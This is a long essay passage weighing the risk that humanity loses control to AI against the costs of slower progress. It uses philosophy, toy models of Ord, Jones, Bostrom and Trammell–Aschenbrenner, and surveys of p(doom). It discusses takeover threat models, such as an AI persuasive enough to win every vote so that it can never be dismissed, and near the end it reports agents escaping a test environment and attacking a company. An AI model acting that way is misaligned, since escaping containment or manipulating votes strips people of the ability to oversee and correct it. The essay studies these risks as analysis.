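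The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that a person achieves something by going through a difficult process that competently causes a result. The friend got the record, but Claude did the difficult part, and the friend may not have known why the winning route was faster.

*Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, describes an "achievement gap", in which something good happens and no person deserves much of the credit. This is the reverse of the responsibility gaps that philosophers already worried about, in which a machine does harm and no person seems to deserve the blame. Danaher and Nyholm think achievement is part of what makes work meaningful, so automation could take away some of that meaning even from people who keep their jobs.

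People can still achieve things that machines do better. People kept playing chess after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and climbing a mountain is still worthwhile when a helicopter could reach the summit. But this works best when nobody needs the result. If a doctor insisted on finding a cure by herself when a machine already had one, her patients would stay ill for the sake of her achievement. So useful work is much harder to preserve as a hobby than chess is.

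Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, protested against this loss at a conference in December 2025. His blog post *Please, Don't Automate Science!* describes a panel whose members planned to replace humans at every stage of research. He stood up and told them that their work was evil, because the room was full of young people who loved research and the panellists wanted to take it away from them. One panellist asked whether he would choose the joy of doing science over a cure for cancer. Togelius answered that people would find a cure eventually, and that getting it sooner wasn't worth giving up science for good.

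That is hard to accept as it stands. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, roughly the number of full-time researchers in the world, so each year's delay could mean about one death for every researcher whose work it protected. Most patients would not think this a fair exchange. Togelius has a better case where little depends on speed, as in cosmology or the study of ancient languages. He also believes humans should be in charge of their own progress, which is a different concern from the joy of research.

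A very short story by Ted Chiang, published in *Nature* in 2000, takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that hasn't received a report of original research for 25 years. The discoveries now come from "metahumans", people altered before birth to have intelligence far beyond normal. Ordinary scientists translate the metahumans' papers, take apart their devices and try to work out how they function. They do this with skill, and some of them enjoy it. The editorial ends with a reminder that the people who invented the technology behind the metahumans were no cleverer than its readers.

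Nobody in the story oppresses the scientists, and patients presumably benefit, but the scientists have lost the chance to discover something first. Their position might be common under comfortable disempowerment, but it could arise just as easily under human-led progress, if people chose to automate all their research. The achievement gap comes from machines doing the work, whoever is in charge. Control still matters because people who have it can keep some fields for themselves, as Togelius wanted, while people without it could do so only if the machines let them.

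### Minor characters

Many people who build AI use Iain M. Banks's Culture novels to picture a good future. In these books, trillions of people live in luxury in a civilisation run by Minds, AI systems that are witty, kind and far more intelligent than humans. According to Parekh, Amodei once called the Culture the closest picture of a good future, and Musk calls the novels the best picture of a future with AI.

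In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky objects that the humans in the Culture are no longer the main characters in their own civilisation. The Minds make the decisions that matter, and the humans' choices change very little. In *The Player of Games*, one of the Culture novels, a human champion travels to a distant empire and beats its emperor at the game that decides who rules. His win is a great achievement, but he was carrying out someone else's plan. He later learns that the Culture's agents manipulated him into going because they wanted the empire to fall.

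Yudkowsky's remedy is to avoid making the first superintelligence a person. A powerful process with no life of its own could protect people, and they might not feel like minor characters beside it. But if the process also made every important decision, people would have no more say than the Culture's humans do, and no person, human or AI, would be directing their history.

Banks gave the humans more power than this criticism suggests. In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), he wrote that the Culture's politics consists of referendums, which anyone can propose and every citizen can vote in. It isn't clear how often humans would vote against the Minds' advice, since the Minds know so much more and could persuade nearly anyone.

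Deciding the course of one's history is an odd thing to want, because no single person ever does, but people seem to want it for the groups they belong to. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander hopes that Americans can tell their children they rose to the occasion, and that the arrival of AI will rank with the American Revolution and D-Day among the country's finest hours. The arrival of AI would also be the last of those hours if it ended with "God".

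Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines under American rule, is said to have preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. One reason he gave was that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. Alexander could call Quezon's preference the nationalist outlook he warns about, but this reason doesn't depend on the rulers' nationality and would apply just as well to rule by AI.

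### Do most people decide anything now?

A shopkeeper in Lima has no influence over the world's direction today, so she may seem to have none to lose. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks readers to imagine being a slave whose master gradually relaxes his rule. Eventually the master lets the other 10,000 slaves decide everything by vote, then gives the reader a vote too. Nozick asks at which stage the reader stopped being a slave. One vote in 10,000 almost never changes the outcome, and a voter in a large country has far less influence.

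The shopkeeper has almost no individual influence to lose in a handover, but would lose a share in the power that people have only together. In February 1986, huge crowds filled a Manila avenue to protect soldiers who had turned against Ferdinand Marcos, and within days he had left the country. No single protester made the difference. Under "God", everybody on Earth could fill the streets and the AI would still decide whether anything changed.

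The objection has more force for people who live under rulers they can't remove even by acting together. A kind AI would probably treat them better than their government does, and the "Parliament of Angels" would give them their first real vote. But their present rulers will eventually die, while an AI might not.

People also gladly let experts decide for them. Passengers don't want a vote on how to land the plane, and patients agree to be anaesthetised for surgery. Neither can take back control partway through, but the flight and the operation end, and afterwards the passengers can choose another airline and the patients can sue a careless surgeon.

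Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) suggests that some of these losses would come even if people stayed in charge. Bostrom describes a well-governed "solved world" that has reached technological maturity. Machines have taken over paid work there, and many leisure activities have lost their practical point as well. Nobody needs to exercise to stay fit, for example, if a pill has the same effect. Discovery would suffer too, since the deepest truths may be few, and a civilisation that had found them would be left with smaller and smaller ones. Bostrom thinks people could still find purpose, for instance by setting goals that only count if they reach them by their own efforts.

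If he is right, people's permanent loss of useful research isn't an objection to disempowerment, because human-led progress would eventually cause the same loss. Disempowerment might only cause it sooner. But people in a solved world would still have things to decide, which may include how many children to have, whether to let people live for a thousand years, and what to do with other galaxies. Some of these questions have no technical answer, so better technology wouldn't make it pointless for people to answer them.

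### Power that people can take back

Whether people have delegated decisions to an AI or are ruled by it depends mostly on whether they can take those decisions back. A formal right to do so isn't enough, because people would have to be able to notice that things were going badly, agree on what to do, and have the AI comply even when it disagreed. They would also need someone else to do the AI's work, which might have to be another AI if no human still knew how to run the power grid.

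A sunset clause could help. An AI government might serve for 20 years, after which people would vote on whether to keep it. But if the AI was persuasive enough to win every vote regardless of how well it governed, people would have the right to dismiss it but never use that right.

Alexander can reply that revocable power is dangerous. If people can take control back from the machines, so can a would-be dictator who claims to speak for the people. Alexander points out that the defenders of freedom have to win every time, since one success is enough for the dictator. In 1986 Marcos fell partly because soldiers changed sides or refused to attack the crowds, and an army of obedient machines would have done neither.

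This is a good argument for an army that won't obey a president who cancels elections, but not for giving the army, or any AI, permanent final authority. The machines could let people overrule them under a condition that humanity as a whole could meet but no small group could, such as a two-thirds majority in two worldwide votes held ten years apart. Correcting a mistake would then be slow, but still possible.

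Anyone who still prefers "God" has to explain what people would gain by giving up this last safeguard. If the AI is as good as Alexander assumes, they will normally want to keep it anyway. The permanent version protects them only from dismissing a good AI by mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they would do so, at a cost of 10 on a scale where permanent bad rule costs 100. Suppose also, generously, that they could always dismiss a bad AI in time. If the chance that the AI is secretly bad is 5%, the expected costs are

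permanent: 0.05 × 100 = 5

revocable: 0.95 × 0.20 × 10 = 1.9

and the revocable version is much better. If the chance is 1%, they are

permanent: 0.01 × 100 = 1

revocable: 0.99 × 0.20 × 10 ≈ 2

and the permanent version wins. Someone who wants to hand over power for good on these numbers has to be about 98% sure that the AI is good and will stay good. Someone who cares about non-domination, or about humanity writing its own history, would add a further cost to the permanent version, and might refuse it even if the AI were certain to be good.

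## Does the case for faster progress survive a risk of losing control?

People who want faster progress usually argue that life has been getting better, so it would be good to reach the better years sooner. Toby Ord thinks this argument has a gap. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by Forethought, he draws humanity's quality of life as a curve that, on the whole, rises over time. He imagines a burst of progress in everything at once, including science, the economy, institutions and morals, that puts civilisation permanently a year ahead. The curve moves a year to the left, and because it rises, most later years are better than they would have been.

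But the curve has to end somewhere. If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as the arrival of an asteroid, the burst replaces a year at today's quality with an extra year at the final quality, which could be far higher. If progress itself causes the end, such as through the invention of an easily built weapon that kills everyone, the end also comes a year sooner. Humanity then loses a year at today's quality and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

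The mathematics comes from Ord's *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, a book chapter in which he measures the value of the future as the area under a curve like this one. If a year today is worth q₀ and a final year is worth q₁, advancing everything by t years changes the total by about

(q₁ − q₀) × t if the end date is fixed, and

−q₀ × t if the end moves too.

Neither result depends on how long humanity lasts or on what happens in the middle of the curve.

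Ord argues that historians can show how much progress has improved life without showing whether it will also bring forward humanity's end, and that the case for faster progress depends on both. He calls himself a natural optimist and doesn't claim that faster progress is bad. He also doesn't address whether progress is better than stagnation.

### Losing control before the end

Humanity could lose control long before civilisation ended, and the years in between might be good or bad. Ord doesn't work through this case, so the following extension of his model is not his own.

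Suppose that life is worth 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 in the next five years. People then lose control for good, and every later year is worth v until civilisation ends on a fixed date, after year ten. The total is

10 + 12 + 14 + 16 + 18 + 5v = 70 + 5v.

If a burst of progress brings everything except the end forward by a year, people skip the year worth 10 and lose control after four years, which leaves six years worth v:

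12 + 14 + 16 + 18 + 6v = 60 + 6v.

The difference is v − 10, so advancing progress helps only if a year after people lose control is worth more than a year today. The good years in between don't affect this, because people get them either way.

The size of v depends on whose lives and which goods count. Someone who cares only about comfort might value a year of comfortable disempowerment at 25, so the burst would produce a gain of 15. Someone who sees no value in a world without conscious beings would value a year of unconscious machines at 0, so the burst would produce a loss of 10. These two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether AI research should go faster.

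The result also depends on which events faster progress brings forward. The table assumes that life under human control would have been worth 20 in the sixth year.

| What comes a year sooner | Total | Change from 70 + 5v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the loss of control nor the end | 80 + 5v | +10 |
| Only the loss of control | 60 + 6v | v − 10 |
| Both | 60 + 5v | −10 |

The top row fits a loss of control that has nothing to do with progress, such as an alien conquest. It fits AI poorly, because people can lose control to AI only after they have built it. In the bottom row v makes no difference, so even a very good machine civilisation would not justify faster progress if that also brought forward the civilisation's end.

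Requiring v to be above 10 is also a low standard. Suppose that the last five years would have been worth 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 under human control, a total of 120. If v is 15, the same five years under machine control are worth 75. Advancing progress by a year gains 5, but keeping control would have gained 45.

Speed could also change the chance of losing control, and in a long future even a tiny change matters more than a year's head start. Suppose that people have a 50% chance of losing control after year five, that civilisation then lasts another 1,000 years, and that each of those years is worth 30 under people and 15 under machines. If the odds stay the same, a year's advance gains 20 or 5, which is 12.5 on average. If the hurry raises the chance of losing control by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss is

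0.001 × (30 − 15) × 1,001 ≈ 15

and the burst does more harm than good. Ord makes a similar comparison for existential risk. In a future of a million years, he estimates, a one-year advance is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of surviving the dangers of our time, and he thinks the improvement would be much easier to achieve.

The curve can't represent some objections to losing control. Ord says that his framework doesn't cover parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms. The objection that people never consented is one of these, and it applies however high v is.

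### Betting on a fixed end

Some readers accept Ord's distinction but still favour faster progress. The online reply *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably confined to one planet and badly governed, while one that lasts until a fixed end has probably spread widely and learned to make good decisions. If so, most of the value lies in futures with a fixed end, where faster progress helps.

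Ord's formulas support a version of this bet, although they depend on the quality of the final year and not on the total value of the future. Suppose the final year would be worth ten of today's, and let p be the chance that the end date is fixed. A year's advance then gains 9 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise, so the expected gain is

9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

which is positive whenever p is above 10%. Ord himself considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. But the online reply also mentions that self-inflicted endings might be 15 times as likely as fixed ones. In that case p is 1/16, or about 6%, and the bet loses.

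The bet looks worse if people can lose control without going extinct. A civilisation on a thousand planets is hard to wipe out, but machines could run every one of them, so we can't tell from its size whether people are still in charge. The extra year at the end might well be a year under machines, and there is no reason to assume it would be worth ten years today.

Another reply is that societies can't do without growth. An ageing country, for example, may need rising productivity just to look after its pensioners. This is a good reason not to let growth stop, but it doesn't show that a country with steady growth should try to double its growth rate.

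Someone who thinks factory farming makes the present worse than nothing has an unusual reason to want faster progress. For that person q₀ is negative, so skipping a year like this one is a gain even if the end comes sooner. Few defenders of progress would want to rely on this argument, because it assumes that progress so far has made the world terrible.

A more promising reply is that faster progress might help humanity avoid a catastrophe altogether. Ord allows that if civilisation faces some risk every year, jumping forward a year could skip that year's risk.

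### Hurrying through the dangerous years

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop this idea into an economic model. They distinguish state risk, which comes from living with a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. Two nuclear-armed rivals face state risk every day, even if neither invents anything. A laboratory that creates a new virus to see what it does adds transition risk.

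Speed helps with state risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that humanity has to get through a century with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year before better technology makes it safe. Its chance of surviving is

e^(−0.002 × 100) ≈ 82%.

If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance of surviving it rises to about 90%. If technology stops halfway, the danger never ends and catastrophe becomes practically certain in the long run.

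The case for faster progress assumes that technology eventually makes the world safe, although so far it seems to have done the opposite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could change that. A poor society uses extra output for food and housing, but a very rich one gains little from consuming more and has a lot to lose, so it gives up more consumption for safety. The annual risk of catastrophe first rises and then falls, as pollution has done in some countries that got rich. In their model, this can happen even if each new technology is dangerous in itself and the government cares little about the distant future. But it requires extra consumption to lose its value quickly as people get richer. Otherwise the risk doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

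They simulate a world in which the risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. That world has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some inputs to make the illustration clear, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

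Speed doesn't reliably help with transition risk. If humanity has to run ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of ending the world, its chance of survival is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, whether the experiments take five years or twenty. If rushing doubles the risk of each one, that chance falls to about 82%. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to argue that if safe AI takes ten steps, people should take them in five years instead of twenty, because that shortens their exposure to the danger. This argument holds if the danger comes from the time between the steps, but many people who fear AI think it comes from the steps themselves.

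In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), took this to mean that slowing down doesn't reduce long-term risk. But in a passage that 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, there can be a limit to how fast growth should be. The danger of stopping growth is therefore no reason to speed it up if it is already fast.

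Other critics doubt that greater wealth would make people safer. A commenter in a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, points out that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. In another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter suspects that the argument fails if the risk from advanced AI peaks at a very high level. But if people have to go through that peak and can't lower it, they should still get through it as fast as possible. The commenter's suggestion that people could lower the peak by spending more on safety first is a stronger objection.

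The argument has a bigger problem when the danger is losing control. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. A future in which humans are comfortable but disempowered counts as survival under that definition, so faster growth could improve humanity's odds of survival in their model while making loss of control more likely.

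Their hope also depends on rich people being able to buy safety. If people lose control while the economy is still growing, the machines that then run the economy may have no reason to pay for returning control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which counts gradual disempowerment among the existential risks, similarly warns that the spending on safety may never happen if AI systems' values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is adding to the danger.

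Faster AI research is also very different from the burst Ord imagines, which advances courts, parliaments and moral understanding by a year along with the machines. The difference matters in one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, where safeguards improve at a pace that growth can't change while technology gets more dangerous. Civilisation then has some chance of lasting if technology advances slowly, but none if it advances fast enough. Elections and legal reform may be safeguards of this kind, which is one reason some writers want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

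### How large a gamble is growth worth?

Even if speed adds to the danger, the gains might be worth it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says the risk figure is made up and only illustrates the trade-off.

Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, and economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. As people get richer, this ratio rises, because another car matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Each further year with the AI brings 10% more consumption at a 1% risk of losing everything, so Jones calculates that people should keep using it until the ratio reaches

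10% / 1% = 10.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use it for 40 years, with a 55-fold increase in consumption and a one in three chance that everyone dies. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, because the ratio at which they should stop is 5 and it is already 6.

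Jones also considers a single gamble at the start, in which the AI either kills everyone or is safe forever. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and at γ = 1 every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lifespans of 200 years |
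|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

It may seem odd that infinite consumption could justify a risk of only 7.1%. With γ = 2, a person's well-being in Jones's model is

7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Someone today has a well-being of 6, and unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7. If the alternative were stagnation, that would justify a risk of 1/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people closer to 7 anyway, and with Jones's other assumptions this halves the acceptable risk.

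Longer lives change the answer so much because this ceiling doesn't apply to them. An extra century of life is more of what extinction would take away. Caring more about future generations can then make the gamble look better. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year is constant and future lives count as much as present ones. Doubling the lifespan doubles the population, so someone who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%. Many people will find that reckless. Jones admits that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. He also notes that it may be best to delay using the AI while safety research can still reduce the risk.

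Extinction is worth zero in these calculations, but comfortable disempowerment would be worth more. To extend Jones's model in a way that he doesn't, take γ = 2, ignore ordinary growth, and let w be people's well-being after they lose control. A risk r of losing control is worth taking for unlimited wealth if

(1 − r) × 7 + r × w ≥ 6

so r can be at most 1/(7 − w) for any w below 6. If losing control is as bad as extinction, the limit is 14%. If it costs people half of the best possible well-being, w is 3.5 and the limit is 29%. If life under machines is at least as good as life today, any risk is acceptable.

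### People who can't wait

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom calculates that humanity loses trillions of potential lives for every second it delays settling the stars. He still tells utilitarians to put safety first, because galaxies last for billions of years and a realistic delay would last only years or decades. Since 1% of a billion years is ten million years, he concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

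That conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about people now alive has more reason to hurry, because they would all die during a long delay. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up this point of view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will eventually die without some great advance in medicine.

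For example, a woman might have 40 years left to live, or 1,000 if superintelligence goes well. If it has a chance p of killing her at once, building it gives her more expected years as long as

(1 − p) × 1,000 > 40

which holds for any p below 96%. But this compares building it now with never building it, and she could also wait. Suppose the risk is 20% today and a year of safety research would reduce it to 15%. Building it now gives her 800 expected years. If she has a 1% chance of dying during the year of waiting, building it next year gives her

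0.99 × 0.85 × 1,000 ≈ 842

so she should wait. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying that year would get only 765 and should want to go ahead. Bostrom finds that the best plan in many cases is to move quickly until people are able to build superintelligence, and then to pause briefly before putting it fully to use.

This is probably the strongest case for speed, because the deaths are certain without it. About 60 million people die every year, and anyone who wants a ten-year delay has to take that seriously if superintelligence could save most of them. Comfortable disempowerment wouldn't weaken the case much for someone who cares only about living longer, since kind machines could cure her as well as obedient ones. But permanent loss of control would also affect everyone born later, whom a calculation that counts only people now alive leaves out. The 85-year-old may care about those later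 generations herself if she has great-grandchildren and hopes they will have children too.

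## Should a defender of progress treat loss of control as the main threat?

Anyone who wants progress to last has several things to fear. Growth could fade because good ideas run short or governments forbid too much. A war could set civilisation back by centuries. Discovery could also continue under machines while people lose all say in it. Money, talent and political attention are limited, so a defender of progress needs some idea of which danger should get the most of them.

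A threat might be the main one because it is the most likely, the most destructive, irreversible, or something people can do something about. For example, the Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. That loss would be total and permanent, but nobody needs to work on it this decade.

### Two threats and some invented numbers

Let a long human-led future be worth 100. There is a 30% chance that progress stalls, and half of the stalls are permanent. A future in which progress never restarts is worth 20. There is also a 10% chance that humanity is disempowered, which is always permanent, and that future is worth v. If temporary stalls cost nothing, the expected losses are

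stagnation: 0.30 × 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 12

disempowerment: 0.10 × (100 − v) = 10 if v is 0.

Stagnation is the larger threat here, although disempowerment would destroy everything if it came. But the order is easy to reverse.

| | Expected loss from stagnation | Expected loss from disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Half of stalls permanent, v = 0 | 12 | 10 |
| A tenth of stalls permanent, v = 0 | 2.4 | 10 |
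| A tenth of stalls permanent, v = 80 | 2.4 | 2 |

The first reversal comes from changing the forecast of how long stalls last, and the second from changing only the judgement of how good life under machines would be. If a tenth of stalls are permanent, the two threats are equal when v is 76. Someone who thought that conscious AI successors would have a future worth more than 100 would have to count that kind of disempowerment as a gain.

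### Steering or speed

In 2021 Crawford, a member of the progress movement, tried to find out why his movement disagreed about the dangers of the future with people who worried mainly about existential risk, even though both groups seemed to want the same future. Many in the second group came from effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Both groups thought the Industrial Revolution had been enormously good for people. But the progress movement worried about the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1970s, while the other group worried about the consequences of the hydrogen bomb.

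His post, *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, describes humanity as riding in a car on a highway. Everyone agrees that the trip is good and that faster would be better, as long as the car doesn't crash. One group thinks the steering is poor and doesn't want to accelerate until somebody fixes it, while the other thinks the car is already slowing down.

Crawford asked people worried about existential risk whether any sacrifice was too great for a small reduction in that risk, and whether they considered new technology good or bad by default. He also asked what the moral and social progress they wanted would look like in practice, and what they made of the many people who would rather stop or reverse progress.

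His example of serious harm from slower progress was poverty. He thought that if faster progress could end poverty a century earlier, failing to speed up would itself be close to a global catastrophe. Accepting that harm for a slight reduction in existential risk looked to him like Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a man hands over his wallet because a stranger promises him an enormous but extremely improbable reward.

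One participant answered that the reduction needn't be slight. He guessed, off the top of his head, that AI safety researchers as a group could lower existential risk by about three percentage points. In the example above, lowering the risk of disempowerment by three points is worth 3 if v is 0, which is more than the 2.4 people would gain from eliminating permanent stagnation. If v is 80, it is worth only 0.6.

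Few participants opposed progress in general. One thought that most work on energy, agriculture and medicine hardly affects existential risk, so people should judge it by its benefits to those alive now. But he expected money to do more good if it went directly to preventing disasters from AI and engineered diseases. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to spend additional money.

Another participant compared the two groups to travelers on different kinds of journey. Tourists with two weeks' holiday want to see a lot and don't mind if they never reach the last town on the map. A family leaving a war-torn country mostly wants to arrive. This explains why the first group is in a hurry and the second will accept long delays, but the danger in this analogy is still a crash. In comfortable disempowerment, the car drives itself safely to a pleasant place, but the passengers can never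 choose a different one.

### Seven hundred more years

Cowen's unusual reason for caring more about growth than about safety is that he doesn't expect advanced civilisation to last extremely long. In a talk at Stanford he guessed that it had another 600 or 700 years left. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he later remembered the figure as 700 or 800, and said the estimate had been "semi-joking, but also semi-serious". He said his argument for growth works only if the time horizon is neither too short nor too long. If civilisation could last extremely long, he argued, people would end up caring only about keeping it alive.

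The arithmetic supports him on this. An economy that grows 3% a year for 700 years ends up about 900 times as large as one that grows 2% a year. But even 2% growth can't last for ten thousand years, because it would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶, and the galaxy has far fewer atoms than that. Over millions of years, growing faster now mostly means reaching the limits sooner.

The horizon also affects what a temporary stall costs. If civilisation has 700 years left and a stall lasts for 100 of them, people lose a seventh of the difference between 100 and 20. With a tenth of stalls permanent, the chance of a temporary one is 27%, so the extra expected loss is

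0.27 × (100 / 700) × 80 ≈ 3.1

which brings the total for stagnation to about 5.5. Disempowerment then costs more only if v is below 45. If civilisation has a million years left, the extra loss is about 0.002 and the threshold goes back to 76. So Crawford's complaint about a lost century is a serious one for people who share Cowen's horizon, and for anyone who cares mostly about people alive now. It is nearly irrelevant to someone who adds up value over a million years.

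But the horizon will be short only if people fail to prevent the wars and other disasters that would end it. A participant in the 2021 discussion suggested that someone might favour growth because they think existential risk is too high for anybody to fix. That view is possible, but it fits badly with the progress movement's usual confidence that people can solve hard problems.

### Would a stalled civilisation stay stalled?

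Good evidence supports the worry about stagnation. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. Birth rates are also falling. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones showed that if the population shrinks steadily and people remain the source of new ideas, knowledge stops growing and living standards level off.

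Neither result shows that a stall would be permanent. In the 2021 discussion, one participant thought stagnation lasting centuries was worth taking seriously but much less likely than other existential risks. If AI could do the work of researchers, it would end the shortage of them and growth would speed up again. Even without AI, populations could eventually recover, and countries that are now poor could bring many more people into research. Since 2021, AI has begun to produce large amounts of mathematics, which makes stagnation from a shortage of researchers less likely and loss of control more likely.

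Crawford is less confident that progress will continue without protection. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a June 2024 debate in Asterisk, he and the magazine's editor, Clara Collier, disagree about how much protection it needs. He thinks effective altruists see progress as almost unstoppable, whereas the progress movement sees it as fragile. For most of history, inventive periods were brief, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. He also thinks public hostility to technology contributed to the recent slowdown, and he mentions a San Francisco mob that set fire to a driverless taxi.

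His history gives reason to think that stalls are common, but it also shows that they end, since people somewhere eventually started inventing again after each one. It therefore supports a figure like 30% for the chance of a stall better than it supports the assumption that half of all stalls last forever.

A stall could become permanent in a few ways. A world government might ban research and never fall, or the population might keep shrinking until nobody was left. A civilisation might also stall partway through the dangerous period Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe, and stay there until a catastrophe ended it. That last possibility gives people who worry about existential risk their strongest reason to worry about stagnation too.

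### Fifty years of caution about reactors

Many people in the progress movement think regulation is the most likely cause of a stall, and nuclear power is their favourite example. *The Enemies of Progress*, an online essay, describes the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a de facto ban on nuclear energy that lasted 50 years, although campaigners had promised sensible guardrails. It concludes that brilliant research is worth little if it is illegal.

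Collier accepts much of this. She calls America's overregulation of nuclear power a terrible mistake and traces the public's fear to reasonable concerns about nuclear weapons and fallout from tests. She can easily imagine warnings about AI causing the same kind of overreaction, because people who draw attention to a real risk can't control how strongly others respond.

Crawford still thinks AI needs safeguards. In the exchange he supports thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and advance planning for more capable models. He compares METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to Underwriters Laboratories, whose testing standards for electrical parts and building materials helped make fires much rarer. But he opposes new agencies whose approval AI systems would need before release. He also opposes licences for chips or training runs, and a worldwide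 tracking system to enforce those licences.

The nuclear example is better evidence of how large the loss can be than of whether it is permanent. While America hesitated, France built more than 50 reactors, and Americans who wanted to change their own policy could point to them. A worldwide treaty on AI would leave no country free to provide that kind of comparison, which is a reason to worry more about a bad treaty than about a bad national law.

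Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* adds that holding AI back could leave people without tools they need against other dangers, such as asteroids and climate change. The same systems that could help somebody design a deadly virus could help somebody else design a vaccine against it. This is a good argument against stopping all work on AI, but some of the tools don't require anything close to superintelligence. In 2022, for example, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

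### How likely is loss of control?

The 10% in the example is invented, but it is within the range that experts give. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked one group for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%. Another group gave a median of 10% when asked for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI.

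The second outcome is only one way of reaching the first, so it can't be more likely. Either the two groups happened to differ, or mentioning control made the danger easier to picture. Either way, readers should be cautious about relying on the difference between 5% and 10%.

Forecasters have disagreed even more widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. Nobody knows whether people who are good at forecasting next year's elections are also good at forecasting the end of the century, and AI experts may have entered the field because they were already worried about the danger.

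These surveys are also old by the standards of AI, and they don't quite measure loss of control. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people remained, so a billion people living comfortably under machines would have counted as survival. In the other survey, each researcher had to decide whether such a life was "severe" disempowerment. Collier makes the same complaint about "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. She has been in plenty of conversations where one person meant extinction and another meant a lush nature preserve run by AI.

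The difference matters a great deal to the ranking. If the 10% consists of a 4% chance of a future worth 0 and a 6% chance of one worth 80, the expected loss is

0.04 × 100 + 0.06 × 20 = 5.2

or about half of what it would be if every form of disempowerment were worthless.

Crawford would rather not put a probability on the risk. According to Collier and Crawford, the progress movement tends to think there are too many unknowns for a probability to mean anything. Collier replies that most arguments about AI concern systems that already exist and how they might perform over the next few years or decades. Saying that nobody can make any predictions about this is itself a strong claim. Refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the choice either, because someone who spends everything on faster growth is acting as if the risk were small.

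Sceptics sometimes rank the threats. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (2026), the interviewer asks Kaplan, a technologist who teaches at Stanford, about the agents that escaped a closed test environment in July and attacked the company Hugging Face. Kaplan compares the risk of extinction by AI to that of aliens landing tomorrow. He regards biological war, and possibly nuclear war, as real existential risks, but thinks people learned to fear AI from films.

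The comparison with aliens is weak. Nobody has seen an alien, whereas companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable and have already seen it escape environments meant to contain it. But Kaplan is right that escaping a test is far from ending humanity. To disempower people permanently, AI systems would have to gain control and then keep it despite everything people tried.

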